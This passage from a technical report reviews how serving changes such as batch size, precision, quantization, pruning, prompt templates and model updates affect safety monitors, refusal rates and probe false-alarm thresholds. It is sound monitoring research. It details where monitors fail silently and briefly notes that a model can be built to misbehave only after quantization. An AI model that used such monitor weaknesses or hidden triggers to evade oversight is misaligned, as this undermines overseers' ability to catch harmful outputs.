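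The same model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, also varied across configurations in bf16, with a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, or almost three problems. In fp32 the standard deviation was zero. The length of the model's answers to a given problem in bf16 had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. The two ordinary models varied less, with standard deviations below 2 points in accuracy and of about 120 and 210 tokens in length. A long chain of thought has more points where two tokens are nearly tied, and more text afterwards in which the answers can diverge.

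Much of this variation seems to come from chance differences on individual problems, since averaging over many answers reduces it. Yuan and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged the reasoning model's accuracy over repeated runs. In bf16, the standard deviation between configurations was 1.7 percentage points with 16 runs per problem and 0.4 with 64. So the configuration can change which problems the model solves in a given run, but it seems to have little effect on average accuracy.

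Differences can arise even when the operator changes nothing. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), whose post Willison's article describes, sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This supports the claim that batch size caused the differences.

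Direct evidence also supports the near-tie explanation. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) compares the predictions of a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, when fixed texts are processed alone and in a batch of 32. The top-scoring next token changed in 62 of 32,640 cases, and in all 62 the gap between the two highest scores was below 0.05. Only 4.3% of all cases had a gap that small, and about 96% of those did not change. Repeating the run with the same batch size changed nothing.

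### Whether the model refuses less often

A serving change that alters a model's text is harmless here if it doesn't make the model behave unsafely more often. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested this by sending small models safety prompts, including harmful requests and attempted jailbreaks, at temperature zero and different batch sizes.

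In the first study, with three models, an automatic scorer found that 0.51% of the safety labels changed with the batch size, compared with 0.14% of the labels on ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions. Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed cases by hand and judged that only 17 were real changes in behaviour. Most of the others were artefacts of the scoring, such as a refusal in different words. The corrected safety rate was about 0.16%, which left little sign of a particular weakness in safety behaviour.

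The scorer was in effect a simple text monitor. Nearly three quarters of the changes it reported in those cases were false alarms, caused by a serving change that altered the wording but not the behaviour. One person did all the manual checking, so the exact share is uncertain.

A larger study of 15 models found no general tendency for safety labels to change more than others. The flip rate ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models and was highest in those whose text changed most with the batch size. Models switched from complying to refusing in 159 cases and from refusing to complying in 81, so the net change was toward safety.

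Kadadekar also reran 55 suspicious cases from the first study. With the standard serving software, 22 labels changed. With batch-invariant kernels in the same software, none did, so rounding seems to have caused the changes.

In a test of whether the other requests in a batch affect a model's response, 28 of the 31 flips went in the unsafe direction. The overall effect was not significant, but the test could only have detected a difference of about 4.7 percentage points or more. Kadadekar could confirm in only 22% of cases that the requests had shared a batch. The models mostly had 1 to 3 billion parameters, so we don't know whether larger ones behave the same way.

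### Monitors that read text

A text classifier runs on its own serving stack, so its score can change even when the text doesn't. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 classifiers for tasks such as sentiment and topic, then changed one serving setting at a time. In fp32, changing the batch shape altered no labels in 226,104 comparisons and moved the probabilities by less than 0.00001. In bf16, the same kind of change moved a prediction's probability by as much as 56.7 percentage points. Label changes were concentrated where the classifier was nearly undecided.

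The researchers prove a condition that guarantees a classifier's label will stay the same. They measure the change in its probabilities as *V*, which is half the sum of the absolute changes across all classes. The leading class can lose at most *V*, and its closest rival can gain at most *V*, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2*V*. If the original gap was larger than that, the label can't change. For example, a classifier that gives 70% to one class and 30% to the other has a gap of 40 points, so its label stays the same for any *V* below 20 points.

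A serving change can leave a classifier's label the same but still affect an alarm that has its own threshold. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when the probability of harm is at least 90%, and a serving change lowers that probability from 95% to 85%. The classifier still labels the text harmful, but the alarm no longer goes off, and an operator who checked only labels would miss this. The alarm's sensitivity to the change depends on how far the probability is from 90%, not from the point where the label would change.

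The effect of lower precision also depends on the classifier's design. Moving from fp32 to bf16 changed no labels for a standard classifier with a small output layer on top of BERT, but it changed about 1% of labels for a GPT-2 classifier that picks the label under which the whole text is most probable. The GPT-2 classifier adds up a score for every token, so rounding errors can build up over a long text.

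The largest effect came from padding, not rounding. Texts in a batch have different lengths, so the software fills up the shorter ones with dummy tokens. The GPT-2 classifiers had these dummy tokens on the left and counted them when numbering each token's position. When a longer text joined the batch, the real tokens in the shorter texts moved to new positions, which changed the classifier's input. About one label in five changed. The problem went away when the researchers numbered only the real tokens, in both training and use. A newer model, Qwen3, had no label changes even with padding on the left, because its position encoding depends only on the distance between tokens.

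Operators can also deliberately change a monitor's input to save money, by asking one language model to judge many items in a single prompt. *Judged in Company* (2026) tests this with 25 items per prompt. Compared with judging each item alone, AUROC changed by between −0.033 and +0.010, a difference many operators would accept. But between 11% and 22% of the decisions depended on how the items were grouped. Gemma-4 flagged 58% of the comments that targeted a race when it judged them individually and 35% when it judged them in groups, while GLM-4 flagged more of them in groups.

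The paper has a mathematical explanation for why AUROC changes so little. Within one group of items, such as the harmless ones, some share of the variance in scores may come from the other items in the prompt. The loss in AUROC is proportional to that share, but the number of flipped decisions is proportional to its square root. If the share falls to a quarter, the loss in AUROC also falls to a quarter, while the number of flips only halves. A small loss in AUROC can therefore accompany a fairly large number of flips.

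### Sampling settings

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) illustrates the effect of temperature with four tokens that have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. With a temperature *T*, the probability of a token with score *z* is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), which gives:

| Score | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| 1.35 | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| 1.0 | 4% | 14% | 21% |
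| −1.0 | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

Two other common settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the *k* most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With *p* = 0.8, the sampler would keep two tokens at a temperature of 1, since 64% and 20% add up to 84%, but three at a temperature of 2.

Sampling settings such as temperature do not directly change the token scores or the activations behind them, because the model computes both before the sampler runs. A new temperature can therefore affect a probe only by changing the text. If two runs at different temperatures produce the same text, a probe reads the same activations in both, apart from rounding.

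An operator can use this to find out where a shift comes from. Write *f* for the probe's average score on a set of answers. After any serving change, the total shift splits into two parts:

*f*(new stack, new text) − *f*(old stack, old text) =
[*f*(new stack, old text) − *f*(old stack, old text)] + [*f*(new stack, new text) − *f*(new stack, old text)]

The first bracket is the effect of the arithmetic on the same text, and the second is the effect of the changed text. The operator measures the first by feeding saved answers through the new stack as input, so that no tokens are sampled. For a change of temperature, the first effect should be close to zero, but it may not be exactly zero because a stack often uses different kernels to read finished text than to generate text token by token.

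No published experiment seems to measure how a probe's scores change with sampling temperature. The closest evidence is about the generated text. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports repeated runs of four models on 876 prompts, with another model judging whether they refused. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate at which the verdict flipped between runs rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Sampling can't explain the 5.1%, which may come from rounding or an inconsistent judge.

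But more flips did not mean more harmful answers. The models complied least often at a temperature of 1, in 3.0% of cases. High temperatures aren't necessarily safer, since the models may just have written answers too incoherent to be useful. Either way, a monitor would have received different text.

Rare outputs make it harder to tell whether a new temperature is harmless. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that tests at temperature zero underestimate risk, because some dangerous answers appear only when the tester samples many times. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer to a prompt in 1% of samples. A run at temperature zero will probably never show it, but the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 samples is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. They therefore object to treating identical outputs as the main goal, which Thinking Machines Lab does, and would rather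 have serving stacks keep the distribution of answers stable. That fits this report's definition of a harmless change, which is also about rates over many requests. But identical outputs are still useful for working out why a particular alarm went off.

Some monitors depend directly on sampling because they detect hallucinations (made-up claims) by asking the model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) compares hallucination detectors at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. At higher temperatures, the answers to a question were generally less likely to all have the same meaning, but AUROC did not consistently improve. If a detector flags disagreement using a fixed threshold, raising the temperature would probably make it flag more correct answers too, and this might not show up in AUROC.

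A monitor that is a language model has its own temperature setting. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tests GPT 5.4 as a judge of software requirements, a task unrelated to safety. The model wrongly flagged about 24% of the good requirements at temperature zero, 25% at 0.3, and 22% at 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. These differences are small and follow no clear trend. The results also varied from run to run at the low temperatures, so lowering the temperature was not enough to make the judge consistent.

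## Experiments that quantize or prune the model

Quantization rounds the model's weights and pruning sets some of them to zero, whereas a new batch size or chip leaves them unchanged. In published tests, frozen probes have mostly kept their AUROC on quantized models, but these tests provide little evidence of how many false alarms a fixed threshold would raise. Quantization can also make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, so some of any extra alarms may be justified.

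### How the methods differ

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, moves each weight to the closest point on an evenly spaced grid that ends at the largest weight in its group. With 4 bits, the grid has seven steps above zero. If the largest weight is 0.7, each step is 0.1, and a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.2. With 8 bits, there are 127 steps, and 0.23 becomes about 0.2315. *KBBQ* (2026) points out that one unusually large number makes the grid coarser for every number that shares it. If the group also contained a weight of 2.8, each 4-bit step would be 0.4, and 0.23 would become 0.4.

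Most quantization methods in practical use try to limit the damage from rounding. INT8 stores weights in 8 bits, and the common version in the bitsandbytes library handles unusually large activations separately in 16 bits. NF4 stores weights in 4 bits, which allows only 16 values, and spaces those values more closely near zero, where most weights are. GPTQ, usually also at 4 bits, rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts those not yet rounded to offset the error on sample text. AWQ uses sample text to find the weights that multiply the largest activations, and scales them up before rounding so that they lose less precision. NF4, GPTQ and AWQ all leave the activations in 16 bits. W8A8 rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits, so the chip can multiply them in faster 8-bit arithmetic.

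*Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the number of bits mainly determines the size of the errors in the weights, while the quantization method also influences how strongly those errors affect a given task. Two 4-bit versions of a model can therefore affect a probe differently.

Quantization error also behaves differently from random noise. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) tests how well a model can continue a pattern from earlier in the text when its activations are rounded or have noise added. The model kept 0.1% of its accuracy when activations were rounded to 3 bits, but 68% with random noise of the same size. Randomising only the sign of each rounding error gave the same result as noise, so the damage came from the pattern of the errors. Part of that pattern is systematic, because rounding turns small values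 into zero. Three bits is much coarser than the formats described above, but the result is a reason not to use random noise to predict how quantization will affect a probe.

### Frozen probes on quantized models

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, for four tasks: detecting harmful requests, detecting high-stakes situations, detecting personal data, and distinguishing unsafe prompts from safe ones that look unsafe. All the probes read the last token of the prompt. Duan trained five probes per task at each of six layers, using a different subset of the data for each of the five.

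Duan then froze the probes and ran them on altered versions of the models, some quantized and some fine-tuned. Before the main run, Duan defined a large drop as a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05, and an unusable probe as one whose AUROC ended up below 0.70. For the quantized models, the results were:

| Quantization | Probe tests | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Unusable probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
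| INT8 and NF4, both models | 480 | −0.0021 | 7 (1.5%) | 0 |
| GPTQ and AWQ, Qwen only | 240 | −0.0059 | 8 (3.3%) | 0 |
| W8A8, Qwen only | 120 | −0.0062 | 1 (0.8%) | 0 |
| All | 840 | | 16 (1.9%) | 0 |

Fine-tuning, by comparison, caused large drops in 43% to 54% of tests. The results for quantization don't depend much on the threshold Duan chose for a large drop. Fewer than 7% of the tests on quantized models showed large drops at any threshold between 0.03 and 0.07. The effect of quantization was also small at every layer depth.

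The table can't be used to rank the quantization methods, because Duan found no public GPTQ, AWQ or W8A8 versions of Gemma. The 840 tests also aren't independent. Each group of five probes shares a model, a task, a layer and a test set, so the tests cover only 168 different combinations. The 16 large drops could come from as few as five of these. None of the large drops involved the high-stakes probes, whose training and test prompts Duan generated from templates. Without those probes, the share of large drops rises to 2.5%.

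Duan suggests that probes keep working after quantization because engineers design it to preserve a model's outputs, which often also preserves the activations that probes read. The experiment doesn't test that explanation. Duan still recommends quick spot checks after quantization, since a few probes got noticeably worse.

### What the study leaves open about thresholds

A company that quantizes a model with a deployed probe would want to know how many harmless prompts the probe flags at the old threshold. Duan's closest measure is the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate. Its median fell by 3 to 12 percentage points, depending on the task. But these medians pool all the updates, and two thirds of the tests behind them used fine-tuned models, so they don't show how much of the fall, if any, came from quantization.

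The test sets were also too small for such a strict rate. Each had at most about 300 prompts, roughly half of them harmless, so a false-positive rate of 1% means one or two prompts. If quantization doubled the rate, the count would rise to three, which would be indistinguishable from chance. With 10,000 stored harmless prompts, the count would rise from 100 to 200.

This rate also normally uses a new threshold for each version of the model, and AUROC uses no threshold, so neither measure would reveal a shift that affected all the scores equally. Duan's results are good evidence that quantized models still separate harmful from harmless prompts along the old probe's direction, but they don't show whether a frozen threshold would raise about as many false alarms as before or several times as many.

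### A larger drop in a similar test

Tim Bakker and Christos Louizos of Qualcomm repeated part of Duan's experiment in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They used the 450 prompts of XSTest, with 315 to train each probe and 135 to test it, and averaged over three ways of splitting the data. Their ordinary linear probes lost more on one of the two models, as this table of average AUROC changes shows (in points out of 100):

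| Model | INT8 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −2.3 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.3 | −0.2 |

Both studies tested the 7B model, and their results for it agree. Duan's other model was Gemma-2-2B, so the 3B model may simply be more sensitive to quantization. The choice of summary also matters, because Bakker and Louizos report means over six layers and Duan reports medians. Most of the loss on the 3B model came from a single layer. If the other five had lost nothing, that layer would have lost about 22 points under NF4 and 14 under INT8, but the median change across the six layers would be zero. In Duan's results, a loss like that would appear only in the count of large drops.

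An operator usually reads one layer, or a few, so neither average predicts what will happen to a particular probe. On the 3B model, a monitor could have become much worse if it read the sensitive layer, but might not have changed noticeably if it read one of the other five. A probe that combined all six layers, by comparing each prompt with a set of stored prompts, lost at most 0.3 points.

### Two less direct tests

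Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NEUROFILTER*, built probes to catch users who try to extract private information from an AI agent, such as an insurance assistant with access to a customer's diagnosis. They compared the probes' accuracy on Qwen2.5-32B in NF4, 8-bit and bf16 precision. At all three precisions, accuracy was above 90% in every layer except the earliest and reached 100% in roughly layers 16 to 47.

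The task was probably easy, though. The insurance data combines 80 prompts with 200 customer profiles, so the same prompt can appear in both the training and test data with a different profile. A probe that classifies every example correctly may have wide margins, and quantization would then have to change its scores a lot to change a verdict. Also, if Das and Fioretto trained new probes at each precision, the result shows that the information is still there after quantization, but not that a probe trained before quantization would still work.

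*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) studies the related problem of detecting models whose safety training someone has removed. The method measures the distance, in standard deviations, between a model's average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the distance fell from 5.67 in fp16 to 5.42 in INT4. This 4.4% drop was the largest among the three concepts that Messenger measured. If the scores were normally distributed, AUROC would be above 0.9999 at either distance.

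The estimate comes from only 16 pairs of prompts, and resampling them gave a 95% range of 4.03 to 10.30 for the fp16 figure. The comparison between formats should be more precise because it uses the same prompts for both. The method finds a new direction for each model, so the result doesn't apply directly to a frozen probe. Like AUROC, the distance stays the same if all the scores rise by the same amount.

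### Measuring whether a direction has moved

Other researchers measure how much quantization changes a model's refusal direction. They compute this direction by averaging the model's activations over harmful prompts and subtracting the average over harmless ones. It is called the refusal direction because adding or removing it can make a model refuse more or less. They then compute the direction for the quantized model and report the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular.

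Varshney argues that this number means little by itself, because two estimates of the same direction in the same model also differ if they come from different prompts. When a researcher splits the prompts into two halves and estimates the direction from each, the expected similarity is approximately

cos ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = *n*ρ²/*d*

where *n* is the number of prompts in each class, *d* is the length of the activation, and ρ is the distance between the class averages divided by the typical spread of a single number in the activation. In one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, *d* is 1,536 and Varshney measured ρ at 61.3. With 89 prompts per class, κ is about 218 and the expected similarity is 0.982. A similarity of 0.98 between estimates from different prompts would therefore be no sign that anything had changed.

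A high similarity can also mislead, because it can still be lower than sampling alone would produce. Varshney discusses a published similarity of 0.996 between the refusal directions of Llama-2-7B before and after quantization. The researchers who published it did not report how many prompts they used. With 100 prompts per class, 0.996 would be above the level Varshney expects from sampling alone, but with 1,024 it could be slightly below.

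Varshney then quantized the 1.5B model in simulation. At INT8, the similarity was 0.9999, with no detectable rotation. At INT4, where the errors in the weights were 17 times as large, the similarity fell to 0.9647. Comparing two halves of the data within the INT4 model gave an average similarity of 0.9803, with a standard deviation of 0.0052, so the direction had rotated by more than noise could explain.

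A cosine similarity of 0.9647 corresponds to an angle of about 15 degrees. At that angle, a frozen probe along the old direction would still pick up about 96% of the new distance between the class averages, which fits Duan's finding that AUROC hardly changes.

The size of the readings may matter more for the threshold. Along the old direction, they were on average about 7% smaller at INT4 and slightly larger at INT8. The effect of shrinkage on false alarms depends on where the harmless readings are. If they have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 7.326 flags 1% of them. Shrinking every reading by 6.7% lowers the mean to about 4.67, and the same threshold then flags only 0.2%. If the mean is instead −5, a threshold of −2.674 flags 1%, but the same shrinkage moves the readings up towards zero and raises the share flagged to 1.6%. AUROC, which measures how well the probe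 ranks prompts, doesn't change in either case. These means are invented, and the 7% comes from a single small model.

Varshney recommends scoring the same prompts on the original and quantized models and fitting a line to the pairs of scores, which would show whether quantization has shifted a real probe's scores or weakened its signal. In constructed data, setting a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of that lost to weakening.

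### Individual features and pruned models

A monitor could also read signals narrower than a whole direction, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder. This second network splits an activation into thousands of features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable thing in the text. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) froze autoencoders for two small models and compared each feature's values on the same text before and after round-to-nearest quantization. Duan counted a feature as surviving if the correlation between its old and new values was above 0.9, and as damaged if it was below 0.5.

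Duan also tested pruning by setting the smallest weights to zero until the model predicted text about as badly as its 6-bit version. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B. Lower perplexity means the model predicts text better.

| Version | Change in perplexity | Features that survived | Damaged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0% |
| 7 bits | −5.6% | 81.3% | 0% |
| 6 bits | +4.0% | 51.3% | 0% |
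| 5 bits | +17.7% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 bits | +46.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% |
| 16% of weights pruned | +6.1% | 38.6% | 0.2% |

At 7 bits, the model predicted text better than the original, as measured by perplexity, even though almost a fifth of its features no longer closely tracked their old values. An operator who relied on perplexity would have concluded that quantization had done no harm.

Most features did not survive at 4 bits, yet the frozen probes in Duan's other study did well on 4-bit models. One reason is that the features were tested with plain rounding, which is cruder than NF4, GPTQ or AWQ, and few companies would deploy a model whose perplexity had risen by 46%. The kind of signal probably matters too. In the 6-bit version of Gemma, 92% of the features in the top quarter by peak value survived, but only 5% of those in the bottom quarter. A probe for harmful requests can combine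 many strong signals, while a monitor that depends on one weak feature has no other signal to use if that feature is lost. Even a surviving feature may need a new threshold, because survival was measured by correlation, which stays the same when all the values are shifted or scaled equally.

Quantization and pruning mostly affected the same features. Of the features that failed to survive at least one treatment, 79% to 86% survived neither, depending on the model. A monitor that works poorly after one is therefore likely to work poorly after the other. This is only indirect evidence about probes on pruned models, and Duan removed less than a fifth of the weights. Heavier pruning could do much more damage, so the reassuring probe results for quantization may not carry over to pruned models.

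### When the model becomes less safe

Quantization can also change how the model behaves. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests whether an operator can skip safety tests if a quantized model still writes well. The study covers six models with up to about 7 billion parameters, each in up to eight quantized versions. Some versions used GPTQ or AWQ at 4 bits, and the others used GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, at 2 to 8 bits.

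In nine cases, a standard measure of answer quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, but the model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of these nine were among the 11 GPTQ and AWQ versions. The largest drop was in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, whose refusal rate fell 68 points under GPTQ while its quality score rose by more than eight. Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell 12 points under GPTQ and 16 under AWQ.

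Kadadekar also had another language model judge the refusals. Its counts differ somewhat from the main ones, but they give a similar picture of the formats:

| Format | Largest change in refusal rate for any model, according to the judge |
|---|---|
| GGUF, 5 to 8 bits | 2.7 points |
| GGUF, 4 bits | 2.7 points |
| GGUF, 3 bits | 8.2 points |
| GGUF, 2 bits | 16.4 points |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 51.4 points |
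| AWQ, 4 bits | 56.8 points |

The number of bits is a poor guide to safety, since the 4-bit GGUF versions hardly changed while some 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ versions lost most of their tendency to refuse. The GGUF versions also came from different software, so the rounding method may not be the only cause of the difference. The largest losses were in small models. No human checked the labels, but a second judge agreed with the first on about 90% of them, and all nine cases still held under the second judge's labels.

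The activations gave almost no warning that a quantized model had lost its refusals. In every GPTQ and AWQ version that Kadadekar examined, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original. By Varshney's argument, a value of 0.97 could hide a small rotation, but the similarity was no lower in the versions that had lost their refusals than in the others, so it couldn't be used to identify them. Messenger found the same mismatch between activations and behaviour in a Llama model fine-tuned to remove its restrictions. The model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts were still 5.45 standard deviations apart, close to the original's 5.67, yet it complied with nearly all the harmful test requests.

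These losses were accidental, but it is also possible to build a model that misbehaves only once someone quantizes it.

### What an alarm after quantization can mean

Whether new alarms after quantization are likely to be false depends on what the monitor reads. An alarm from a prompt probe is about the user's request, and quantizing the model doesn't change what users ask for. If such a probe raises more alarms on the same kind of traffic after quantization, its scores have probably shifted. Some of the new alarms may be for attacks that the probe used to miss, but most will be false because harmless requests are much more common than attacks.

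A monitor that reads a model's answers can raise more alarms either because the model gives more harmful answers or because the monitor wrongly flags more harmless ones. Suppose 1,000 out of a million daily requests are harmful, and the model complies with 10% of those before quantization. If quantization lowers its refusal rate by 21 percentage points, as GPTQ did for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model in Kadadekar's study, the number of harmful answers rises from 100 to about 310. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful answers would then raise about 190 more correct alarms. If the model's behaviour instead stayed the same and the classifier's false-positive rate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, there would be about 200 more false alarms. The daily totals would look almost the same in both cases, but staff could tell them apart by reading a sample of the flagged answers.

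The number of alarms can stay steady while the model becomes less safe. On the Llama model that lost 68 points, a prompt probe could flag the same requests as before, but each harmful request it missed would be much more likely to get an answer.

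## Experiments that change the tokenizer, the prompt format or the model version

A new tokenizer or prompt template changes the tokens a model receives, whereas quantization and pruning change only how the model processes them. There is little evidence on changing the tokenizer or the template alone. Most of the available evidence comes from tests of new model versions, which often change the template as well as the weights. In those tests, monitor thresholds left unchanged have often failed.

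### How the input changes

A new tokenizer can split the same text in different places. If the old vocabulary has an entry for "jailbreak" and the new one doesn't, the word might become two tokens, "jail" and "break", and the model would compute two activations instead of one. If a prompt ends with that word, a probe that reads the last token may get the activation for "break" instead of the one for the whole word. Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini average their scores over runs of ten tokens, and each run would cover less text if the new tokens were shorter.

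When the operator supplies no system text, some templates insert a default, such as a sentence telling the model that it is a helpful assistant. Suppose a new version puts 60 tokens of this text in front of a 20-token question. If the probe averages over every token in the prompt, the question's share of the average falls from 100% to 25%. The operator can average over only the user's tokens, but their activations still change because each token's activations depend on the tokens before it.

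Chat templates also end the prompt with markers that signal the start of the model's answer. A probe that reads the last position therefore reads a marker rather than the user's text. If the new template ends with a different marker, the probe reads a different token than before in every conversation.

Every request gets the same added text, so a template change could easily shift most scores in the same direction, and that kind of shift adds the most false alarms.

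### The same weights with a different prompt

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* tests a change of prompt with the weights fixed. Bakker and Louizos gave six chat models multiple-choice trivia questions and trained two kinds of probe at the last position of the prompt, one to predict which option the model would choose and the other to predict which option was correct. They then froze the probes and asked the same questions with a shorter prompt that had only the question, the options and the word "Answer:".

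The average AUROC of the probes for the correct answer fell by 11.1 points, from about 0.93 to 0.82. Their true-positive rate at a 10% false-positive rate fell by 23.7 percentage points. The probes for the model's own choice were much more stable, with most AUROC changes within a few points. For comparison, the largest average loss that Bakker and Louizos found after quantization, with a different set of probes, was 3.6 points.

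So a change of wording can degrade a probe more than 4-bit quantization does. But neither kind of probe detects anything unsafe, and we don't know which of the two a probe for harmful requests would resemble. If the models also answered less accurately with the shorter prompt, part of the loss may come from a real change in what they computed. Rewriting the prompt is a bigger change than many template updates. The results don't show how a frozen threshold would perform.

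### Tokenizer updates

There is very little evidence on tokenizer updates alone. Duan considered only updates that keep the tokenizer. Shire and Kim tested one update with a new tokenizer, from version 0.2 to version 0.3 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, but excluded it from their main results.

A probe's threshold was set on the old version to flag 1% of harmless prompts. On the new version, the false-positive rate was 0.985 times as high, with a 95% range of 0.873 to 1.095 across different splits of the prompts, so there was no detectable change. But the update added only 768 vocabulary entries, and it came with other changes to the model.

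The base models behind these two versions are a cleaner comparison because only the tables with one row per vocabulary entry grew. All 289 weight tables in the body of the model are bit-identical. The activations for XSTest's safe prompts were also byte-identical, as we would expect if none of the new entries appeared in those prompts. Adding entries that ordinary text doesn't use therefore seems harmless, but we can't infer from this what would happen with a tokenizer that splits ordinary words differently.

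### Frozen thresholds on new model versions

Shire and Kim mainly studied how false alarms change when a new version of a model replaces the old one. For each of 16 updates to public models with up to 9 billion parameters, they trained linear probes on the old version to detect harmful prompts and set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then ran the same prompts through the new version without changing the probe or the threshold. They tested two of the updates on two datasets and the other 14 on one, for a total of 18 comparisons.

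As in their hardware test, Shire and Kim averaged the results over 1,000 reshuffles of the prompts. With 1,000 harmless prompts, a 1% threshold is near the tenth-highest score, so it depends heavily on a few prompts.

Six of the first seven updates turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model. The seventh replaces one base model with a newer one. Both versions received the raw prompt without any template, so the input was the same. The table gives the results on Aegis 2.0, a public set of labelled prompts:

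| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to chat | 3.1 | 38.0% → 57.0% | 0.917 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B, base to chat | 2.4 | 42.0% → 54.1% | 0.916 → 0.921 |
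| Llama-3.1-8B, base to chat | 2.2 | 41.1% → 53.5% | 0.917 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |

The share of harmless prompts that the Mistral probe flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio in the table is slightly above 15 because it is averaged over the reshuffles. But AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons, so an operator who checked only AUROC would have kept all the probes. None of them had gone stale by Duan's criteria.

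The failure also appeared on a second dataset and with a second type of probe. On WildGuardMix, the Mistral update multiplied the false-positive rate by 9.5 and the Llama-3 update multiplied it by 2.1. When Shire and Kim replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, the rate at least doubled in seven of the nine comparisons in this first group, compared with eight for the linear probe. A looser threshold reduced the ratios, as the bell-curve calculation predicts, but with a 5% target the Mistral ratio on Aegis was still 5.2, so the probe would flag roughly a quarter of harmless prompts.

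Wherever false alarms at least doubled, the probe also caught more harmful prompts. In one update, from Mistral-7B-Instruct version 0.1 to version 0.2, the false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its old value, and the share of harmful prompts the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. Despite this drop in detection, AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

That release also changed how the model encodes the positions of tokens. The base versions of the two models differ in the same settings, but moving a probe between them barely changed its false-positive rate. So the settings alone may not explain the failure, although the two tests used different data and different ways of reading the prompt.

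### When the prompt changes too

The other nine updates start mostly from chat models, and Shire and Kim gave each chat model its own template. In three of the nine, the text that reached the model changed along with the weights. Their main probes average over the tokens of the user's message, but they also tested probes that read the last position of the template. This table gives the false-positive rate on the new version divided by the rate on the old one:

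| Update | What changed besides the weights | Average over the message | Last position | XSTest safe prompts, average over the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 3.1 | Default system block added, position settings | 2.25 | 0.495 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5 | Default system text | 1.03 | 0.24 | 2.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned version | Raw text replaced by a chat template | 5.87 | 0.53 | 10.4 |
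| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | Position settings | 0.055 | 0.045 | 0.27 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | Position settings | 1.17 | 0.79 | 2.2 |
| Four later training steps of OLMo-2 and Tulu-3 | Nothing | 0.78 to 1.06 | 0.75 to 1.15 | 1.0 to 1.14 |

In the first three rows, the result depends on where the probe reads. After the Llama update, a probe that averages over the message raises more than twice as many false alarms as before, while one that reads the last position raises about half as many. After the OLMo-2 update, the averaging probe raises nearly six times as many and the last-position probe about half as many. Shire and Kim also reselected the layer for the last-position probes, so the reading position may not be the only cause. Still, an operator can't assume a result for one design applies to the other.

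The last column shows a different risk. The Qwen update hardly changed the false-positive rate on WildGuardMix, but the probe flagged 2.4 times as many of the safe but harmful-sounding prompts in XSTest. The Phi update had a similar effect, although its prompt format did not change. An operator who tested the probe on stored prompts that were mostly ordinary requests could find nothing wrong, while users who asked innocent questions about sensitive subjects got twice as many false alarms.

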